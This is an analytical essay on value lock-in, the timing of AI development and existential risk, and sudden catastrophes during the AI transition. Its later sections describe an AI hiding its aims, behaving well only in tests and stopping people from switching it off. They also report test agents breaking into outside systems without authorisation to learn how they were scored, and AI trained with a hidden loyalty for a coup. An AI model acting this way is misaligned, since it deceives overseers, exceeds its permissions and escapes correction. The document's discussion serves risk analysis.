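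Advanced technology could also protect a society from nature. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because the dust they throw up could block sunlight for years and kill crops. A civilisation of AIs with nuclear power could survive without crops.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Hitler's supposed thousand-year empire lasted 12 years before its enemies destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in the West were obviously richer and happier. A world government, or one country far stronger than all the others, would face neither threat.

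Such a government would still have to prevent rebellions. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a loyal AI watches every person all the time. They estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than 1% of that output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, depending on the period and the measure. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take between 12 and 39 years. Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would probably be enough to prevent rebellions.

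Even if power stayed divided, conquest could stop if defence became so much easier than attack that countries could keep what they had indefinitely. In the past this advantage never lasted, because attackers eventually found ways to deal with castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks space may be different. An invading fleet would have to cross several light years in full view of the defenders, who could surround their star with a cloud of dust. A ship travelling near the speed of light would hit each grain with explosive force. If so, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it, and the rules for dividing up the stars would affect who held them for as long as they mattered. People's values could still change, because ideas could spread from one system to another.

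Each of these developments leaves some other source of change in place. A dictator who does not age could still be assassinated, and a country safe from invasion could still have a revolution. A government that wanted its values to last would need several of these developments at once. The most important is AI that stays loyal, because it could provide the government's soldiers, police, officials and successors.

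### Lock-in escape velocity

A government wouldn't need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill describes a world government that is fairly sure of staying in power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the following 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues had earlier described a similar process, and pointed out that it also spreads out the cost. The rulers could even secure their own position first and decide later which values to preserve.

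If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, ten periods cover 10,230 years. A government's chance of surviving all ten depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table compares three cases, each starting with a 10% chance of losing power in the first decade.

| Years since the start | Same risk every year | 10% risk in each period | Risk halves with each period |
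|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 72.9% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 70 | 47.8% | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| 310 | 3.8% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| 10,230 | almost 0% | 34.9% | 81.3% |
| 10,485,750 | almost 0% | 12.2% | 81.3% |

If the yearly risk of losing power never changes, as Schwitzgebel's calculations assume, the government is very unlikely to last even a few centuries. If the risk is instead 10% in each period, the government has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years. It will still lose power eventually, even though its yearly risk has fallen by a factor of about 500 by the tenth period. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

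If h(t) is the hazard rate for losing power at time t, the chance of surviving until then is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

A government can last forever only if its total hazard over all future time is finite. As MacAskill notes, this requires the hazard rate to fall faster than 1/t. In the middle case it falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which isn't fast enough. In the last case it falls roughly in proportion to 1/t², because each period is twice as long as the previous one and has half the risk.

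This condition is hard to meet. In the tenth period, the government in the last column can have only a 0.02% risk of losing power over 5,120 years, or about one in 26 million a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. The government's total risk, from disasters, rebellions, mistakes and unforeseen events, would have to be much smaller than the risk humanity faces today from nature alone. A long record in power wouldn't prove that the risk was this low, since the Ottoman dynasty fell after ruling for about six centuries.

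In the last column, almost 90% of the total risk comes in the first 70 years. If a government reaches escape velocity, its opponents will have had most of their chances to stop it during those years, long before anyone could know it would last. MacAskill thinks AGI is close enough that some people may already be in a position to reach escape velocity. He suggests the American founders may even have done so. If the United States were first to build superintelligence, and the world's AI-enforced institutions then followed its liberal ideas, a constitution written in 1787 would have shaped the future for as long as those institutions lasted.

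### Where the estimate of a third comes from

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. It could mean a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing. It could also mean that this century will certainly settle some things and leave others open.

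His essay for Forethought gives his reasons. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks AGI would probably lead to explosive technological progress, and that even a small lead would then let one country or alliance become far stronger than the rest. Its leaders would want to protect themselves from new weapons and ideologies, at least for a while. If they could also expect to live indefinitely, they would have more to gain from keeping power.

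He adds that people in power have often tried to keep it or to impose their beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade to destroy the Cathars, a Christian sect. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god but one. He gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", and later Egyptians demolished many of them. These cases are good evidence that some rulers would try to make their values permanent, but whether they would succeed depends on the technology.

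The estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, explosive progress a 70% chance if AGI arrives, and permanent lock-in a 50% chance after that, the chance of all three is about 32%, close to MacAskill's estimate of one third. If the last two probabilities are 50% and 30% instead, the result falls to about 14%. Nobody has data that would rule out either set of numbers.

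MacAskill also thinks that most of the reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from people. This view depends on how much he thinks possible futures differ in value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding both this century, and that if it does, it has a 10% chance of the best possible future and otherwise achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill's figures for survival and for the average value of a future with survivors are close to these. Learning whether humanity survives would remove only about 2% of the variance, because nearly all the uncertainty is about what survivors would do. If survivors instead had a 90% chance of the best future, it would remove about 64%. So someone who thinks that most futures with people in them would be wonderful can agree with MacAskill about the technology and still think extinction matters most.

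Another argument is that some kind of lock-in is likely eventually. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky points out that an open society has repeated chances to lock itself in, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. This argument treats lock-in as an absorbing state, one that can't be left once entered, so it doesn't show when lock-in would happen or which values would win.

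### Would an AI keep its values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) thinks MacAskill too quickly infers stable values from immortality. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it, and old programs tend to stop working well.

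Finnveden and colleagues agree that accurate copying isn't enough. An AI that does useful work has to learn, and what it learns might change its goals. Suppose its makers told it to protect every citizen, and people later began making digital copies of themselves. The AI would have to decide whether the copies were citizens, a question its makers might never have considered.

The government could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it to decide. But someone would have to explain the new world to the copy, and its answer might depend on which facts and arguments it heard first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them compare their conclusions. That would remove random differences between them, but it wouldn't help if the same argument misled every copy in the same way.

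It may also be unclear whether an AI has been misled or has learned something. If every copy that hears a certain argument concludes that the constitution is unjust, the founders might call this a malfunction, while their critics would call it progress. A government that feared change above all could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or even stop all work in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think that would probably work, so a society might keep its values stable by giving up its ability to discover that they were wrong. They also accept that every society willing to reflect might eventually reach much the same values, in which case only societies that refused to reflect could preserve their original ones.

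They consider this the least certain part of their case. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, but they admit they can't rule out every cause of drift.

All of this assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. The AI would only need to be human-level, its values would only need to be close to the intended ones, and a dominant government could take its time because it could ban less carefully built rivals. But the government has to become dominant first, and while competing it may have to use the fastest AI it can get instead of the safest. If it loses control of that AI, they expect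 AIs with unintended goals to end up in charge. They don't discuss whether a world run by such AIs would be stable, though these AIs could also have trouble reliably passing their goals on to their successors.

### Would competition keep the future open?

Hanson thinks MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any departure from its values. Or many groups could compete until the values that help their holders survive and multiply became the most common. Early choices matter enormously in a takeover because they decide whose values are imposed, but they may hardly matter under competition, since the same values would become common from many different starting points.

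Hanson doubts that a takeover is likely. He thinks the only route in MacAskill's book that seems remotely capable of producing one is the sudden rise of a single AI far more capable than everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that. The 2025 essays rely less on a single AI, because they also allow for a dominant country or alliance, or a permanent balance of power. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a lock-in that lasts that long.

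Hanson had earlier made a similar objection to Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson's point was that a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. Karnofsky accepts that technology is less likely to remove this source of change than to remove ageing or bad weather, but he sees three ways the threat of attack might end. Whoever builds advanced AI a few months early might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and use it to end the competition. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack.

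Karnofsky also notes that the future Hanson expects is fairly predictable. If the population of digital minds grew until they had to work constantly to survive, the hardest-working and most aggressive would end up with most of the galaxy. Competition would keep causing change, but it would leave little choice about what kind of beings took part in it. Keeping the future open would require restraining both governments that wanted to make their values permanent and competition that eliminated all values except the winners'. Karnofsky says he is far from confident about any of this.

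MacAskill calls this need for restraint the lock-in paradox, because people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything permanent. In his 2022 book, he argued for international rules strong enough to stop any one country from dominating, so that people with different values could keep debating those values. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to do this would itself be dangerous, and that its rules could make the world's values converge much faster than competition would. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. An expiry date would help only if the people in charge couldn't extend it, and a government on its way to escape velocity would use its first ten years to secure the power to extend it.

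## Is the transition more dangerous than what comes after it?

A government on its way to escape velocity would face most of its danger in the first few decades. Some writers think humanity is in the same position. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering technologies that could destroy them. Some would limit their use of these technologies and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest would die out. According to the time of perils hypothesis, we are in such a period now, and the risk of existential catastrophe will drop to a very low level if we survive it.

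Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends heavily on whether the risk falls after the transition. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,030 years is 0.99¹⁰³⁰, or about 0.003%. If it is 1% a year for 30 years and 0.01% a year for the next 1,000, the chance is about 67%. Getting through the first 30 years is also far more valuable if the risk then falls, because survivors would have a 90% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, compared with 0.004% if the risk stayed at 1%.

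### Thorstad's challenge

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the first belief undermines the second.

Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly 1,000. Yet halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life in both cases. Halving a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it preserves is worth less.

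The answer changes if the risk will soon fall. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The calculation assumes a 20% risk in each later century until the time of perils ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
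| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is very valuable only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and who should do almost anything to survive it. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

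A transition to advanced AI that takes a few decades would easily be short enough for the argument. It is harder to show that the risk will be very low afterwards. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan hoped humanity would become wiser, and Ord hopes so too, but Thorstad thinks neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. For example, a united world might care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. Thorstad estimates that those in charge would then value reducing the risk at most twenty times as much, which is far less than the argument needs.

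Others expect technology itself to make us safe. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster. This protection can't account for much of the fall in risk, because Ord estimates that natural disasters are only a tiny part of today's risk.

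Thorstad leaves aside the most important argument here, that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every risk. Such a power would need the same loyal AI police and officials that could make a tyranny permanent. People who expect AI to make humanity safe in this way therefore also expect some form of lock-in. If the wrong people or the wrong AI held that power, an existential catastrophe would already have happened, even if the risk afterwards were low.

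### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. People who live under a volcano face a state risk, which grows the longer they stay. If they escape by boat across a stormy strait, they face a step risk, which comes from the crossing itself and doesn't depend on how long they lived under the volcano. Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

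The years before superintelligence carry state risks such as nuclear war, and building it carries a step risk. Waiting increases exposure to the state risks but may reduce the step risk. If the state risks total 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay improves humanity's overall chance of survival if it cuts the step risk by more than that. A slightly smaller cut can also be enough, because humanity might not have survived the transition even if it had survived the wait.

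Damon Binder worked out when to stop waiting in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). If the background hazard is h and the step risk after t years of waiting is p(t), the chance of surviving both is

e^(−ht) (1 − p(t))

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe step, 1 − p, grows each year by a percentage larger than the annual background hazard. For example, if the step risk is 20% today and safety research halves it every ten years, the chance of a safe step grows by about 1.7% over the next year, so waiting that year is worthwhile if the background hazard is below about 1.7%.

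| Background risk a year | Best time to wait | Step risk by then | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 1.4% | 95% |
| 1% | 7 years | 13% | 82% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

So two people who fully agree about the danger of AI can still disagree by decades about when to build it. Bostrom's book favours the top row. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a reading group on the book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a step risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble. He also noted that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than humanity as a whole. If safety research makes such people willing to build AI sooner, it may not always reduce the total risk.

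### Moving through danger faster

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment firm, argue that concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed technology up. In the simplest model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is then

∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through it. Doubling the speed halves the total, because people spend half as long at each level. If a stage with a yearly risk of 0.2% lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe during it is about 10%. If it lasts 25 years, the chance is about 5%.

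Unless technology stops advancing, someone has to pass through its riskier levels eventually. Acceleration can look dangerous to people at the time because they reach those levels sooner. Stopping for good at any level with some risk makes a catastrophe certain in the end. If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't raise the chance that one eventually happens.

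This doesn't explain why the risk should ever fall, which was Thorstad's question. A second model adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety. In this model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. But as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the government spends more on safety. The risk rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use to describe how some kinds of pollution rose and then fell as countries became rich.

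The main assumption is that spending can buy safety, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. The benefit of extra consumption must also shrink quickly enough, with each doubling of income improving people's lives less than the one before. If every doubling improved lives by the same amount, the hazard rate would fall only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for anyone to survive forever.

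With a risk of 0.1% a year today and economic growth of 2%, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival in the model. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small for much the same reason that a ten-year delay lowers the chance by only about one point. If going faster added even one percentage point to the step risk from AI, the leap would do more harm than good.

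Speed has a different effect when the danger comes from developing technology instead of having it. If the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of development, Ȧ, going faster makes no difference to total risk, just as a Russian roulette player who must pull the trigger six times gains nothing by doing it slowly. If the hazard rate rises with the square of the speed, perhaps because people make more mistakes when they run many experiments at once, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Good policy can soften this effect, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the overall result is ambiguous. They also stress that their argument is not a case against regulation, since the safety in their model comes from governments becoming much stricter.

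Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption was the source of danger. He pointed out that AI and engineered viruses are dangerous mainly because of advances in technology, not consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this objection. A harder objection to answer is that some safety technology is itself dangerous, so a richer society can't always simply buy more safety. For example, someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth.

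The model also assumes that someone makes the best decision for everyone. Growiec and Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. A country that slows down its AI companies pays the whole cost in lost income, but most of the people it protects live elsewhere. The assumption is therefore a serious weakness in a model meant to apply to an AI race. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This rules out stagnation as the safest policy in most cases, but it leaves open whether AI could push growth past the safest rate.

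### A century in a decade

Technological progress might also speed up while the institutions that keep it safe do not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the risk, while safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology and divide the risk by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slower than linearly with time, but none if it grows faster than linearly.

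MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this kind of mismatch. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They think that if these trends continue until AI matches the total effort of human researchers, AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

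To show what that would be like, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

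MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technological progress would speed up but people's thinking would not. If both sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. Instead, relative to the pace of technology, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting about Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required them to give at least 15 days' notice.

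MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress. AI might help people make decisions more quickly, but some decisions will come before anyone has AI good enough to help, and some solutions may be possible only before then. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electricity for about forty years after the first power stations opened,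 because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. A hospital wants evidence before it lets software make medical decisions, and regulators may demand more. On this view, people would learn from small accidents before relying on AI for anything that could cause a large one. They think the best policy is to make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, instead of preparing for a sudden leap to superintelligence.

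Narayanan and Kapoor's history of adoption is convincing, but it applies less well to AI companies. A company that builds an AI programmer can use it the same day to help build the next one, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a factory to be rebuilt. Some harms also require very little adoption. A group that wanted to design a virus would need access to only one capable model, even if few businesses were using it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the group still has to make and spread the virus, and that governments can set up defences at those stages.

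Both sides could be partly right. AI might advance very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of society takes decades to adopt it. Ordinary users would gain years of experience with AI, but mostly with systems far weaker than those inside the companies. If progress is gradual inside the companies too, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no single dangerous step, and the risk from AI would be more like the long-running risks of other technologies.

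### The argument over pace in 2026

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

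The threshold is high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while AI becomes safer. If people have 40 years left on average and their yearly risk of dying is constant, that risk is 2.5%, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, so each year of delay is much riskier for individuals than for the species. In most of his examples the best delay is less than ten years. He often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

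Adding up expected years of life in this way has an obvious problem. The same method would favour a treatment that killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each, an average of 42 years per person, yet few people would permit it. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose the most from extinction and the least from a delay. His calculation is a good reminder that delay has victims, but it isn't enough by itself to decide what humanity should do. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He was 58 when he wrote this, and was worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

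Häggström also criticised Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for arguing in favour of acceleration. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, however, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could allow a year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make such research much more productive than it was a few years ago. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first proposal, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. The other two are much harder to achieve because they need agreement between rivals.

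The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has set out four ways to slow down a leading AI company. The company could stop improving its best models for a while and use all its computing power to serve customers. It could reserve fixed shares of that power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could do its AI research with models that are nine months old. Or it could accept a limit on the risk it creates, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside experts judging whether it complies.

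Even with a 1% limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, a company that stayed at the limit for 30 months would run a 26% risk overall. Two such companies would together run a 45% risk.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examined what it would take to keep such a limit without letting a rival overtake. Slowing down or pausing helps only if people use the time to make later models safer. If a company makes the same advances over a longer period, the step risk stays the same and people spend more time living with dangerous models. A pause prevents new steps but leaves the existing models in use.

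Gan's main example, which relies on the AI Futures Project's estimates, covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without further safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take just over 17 months if the leading company used all its computing power for safety research. The company has 30 months in total, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if it stopped. The company therefore can't meet both the limit and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes.

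The company could use the time to do the safety research first and the development afterwards. It would give up less progress than it might seem, because its computing power quadruples every year in the example. If it starts development a year late, an eighth of its computing power will produce as much progress as half would have at the start. A version of this plan that puts all the spare computing power into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

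Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so these numbers are only an illustration. Regulators would have to set the limit before they knew whether anyone could meet it. If an agreement with the rival gave the leading company another year, safety research would need to be only about 41% as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 57%, to have any chance of meeting the limit in time.

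## Which sudden catastrophes are argued to threaten the transition?

People who fear the transition worry about several kinds of catastrophe, four of which could unfold within months or even days. An AI might take control from people, a small group might use AI to seize power, rival states might go to war over who leads in AI, or the means of killing millions might reach people whom nobody can deter. In each case, AI would make the catastrophe possible before people had built the means to prevent it, so the danger would be greatest partway through the transition.

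### An AI takes control

This scenario usually starts when a company trains an AI whose aims differ from those the company intended. The AI behaves well in tests, either because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving or because good behaviour leads the company to rely on it. The company gives it more work and more access to computers, and people check less of what it does because there is too much to read. Eventually the AI, or many copies of it working together, becomes able to stop people from switching it off, and does so. The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is one version.

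The danger lasts from when an AI becomes able to win such a contest until people can reliably tell what an AI is aiming at. If reliable checks come first, there is no dangerous period. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think people could easily lose control during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AIs doing AI research entirely on their own. Human supervision would then be at its lowest during the period of fastest change in the systems.

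Ordinary testing may not reliably show whether an AI has hidden aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI has them. If an AI with hidden aims would reveal them in one test out of 100, and this one passes 500 tests, the chance falls to less than 0.1%. But if such an AI can tell tests from real work and behaves well in every test, passing 500 of them leaves the chance at 10%. Testers would then need another method, such as working out the AI's aims from its internal workings.

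In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The evaluation group METR found that hundreds of agents took part in OpenAI's case, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

These incidents are good evidence for part of the scenario, namely that capable agents do things nobody authorised, that they can do them together, and that their developers may not notice at once. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take control. METR judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how their test would be scored, which is a narrow aim. People who fear a takeover answer that a narrow aim could be enough, because a far more capable AI that cared only about its score would still have a reason to stop people from changing the score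 or switching it off. Whether training produces aims that last beyond a single task therefore matters more than whether agents break rules, and the incidents provide little evidence about such aims.

The summer's break-ins were arguably early warnings of the kind that Barnett and his co-authors expect, which would give people a chance to fix problems before AI could take over the world. But a warning helps only if people remove the cause. If developers retrain an AI until it no longer misbehaves in tests, they may have changed its aims or taught it to avoid detection, and the test results would be the same either way. The argument that AI could take over is strongest if developers can't tell which happened and keep building more capable systems anyway, and much weaker if progress is slow enough for them to learn from several failures.

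### A small group seizes power

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration. Civilians can also refuse to cooperate, as they did when rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920. Civil servants would not work for the new government, unions called a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

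Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them, then sell it to the army and the civil service. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into rivals' computers and design weapons. The plotters might be politicians, generals or company executives.

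Replacing officials with obedient AI could make an illegal order more likely to get through. Suppose the order has to pass through ten officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing or exposing it. It has about an 11% chance of getting through. If AI replaces nine of the officials, the chance rises to 80%.

A coup of this kind becomes possible once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. It becomes much harder if laws and technical checks later prevent any one person from commanding all of that AI. A group that took over between those two points might use its AI to stay in power permanently.

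Historical evidence supports the idea that coups need cooperation, but it doesn't show that human refusal reliably prevents them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Successful coups in rich democracies have been very rare, partly because soldiers have been unwilling to take part. Courts, newspapers and voters also matter, and AI would not remove all of these obstacles at once. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI soldiers, so there is no direct evidence of how much easier they would make one.

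AI soldiers could even make coups harder, because copies of the same AI will probably all respond alike. If their makers have trained them well to refuse illegal orders, a plotter may find none who will obey, whereas a thousand human officers may include a few who will break the law. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to train AI to refuse such orders, and governments to divide control of military AI among several people.

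But the same uniformity makes a hidden loyalty far more dangerous. A plotter would have to approach a thousand officers one by one, risking exposure each time, but could corrupt a thousand copies of an AI by changing only the original. If that AI then helped to train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. The protection therefore depends on how well outsiders can inspect the way a company trained its AI, and an army that feared falling behind a rival might deploy the AI without waiting for an inspection.

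### Rival states go to war

States sometimes start wars because they expect to be weaker later. Suppose states A and B share something worth 100 points. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 10 points from the fighting itself. A is about to make an advance that would raise its chance of winning to 90%.

If B fights now, it gets an average of 50 − 10 = 40 points. If it fights later, it gets an average of 10 − 10 = 0, so A could then leave it with almost nothing. Both would do better if A left B half for good, since they would avoid the losses of a war. But even if A promised this, nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. B may therefore attack now, even though both sides are rational and know all the facts.

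Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this logic to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union while only America had nuclear weapons, and that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Neither attack took place. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country close to superintelligence would similarly alarm its rivals, who might fear that it would dominate them forever, or that it would lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

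*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would warn the others that it would sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. Ideally, little of this would be necessary, because each side would expect its project to fail and would agree to inspections instead.

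The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds, rather than retaliation after an attack. It therefore doesn't require each side to have weapons that can survive a first strike, or even to know who carried out the sabotage. They think AI projects are easy targets at present because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, many AI companies have poor security, and the best chips come only from fragile supply chains.

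#### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. This is difficult because AI improves gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare this progress to slicing a salami, since no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late, because the time between crossing the line and gaining a decisive advantage might be too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this interval at months or years.

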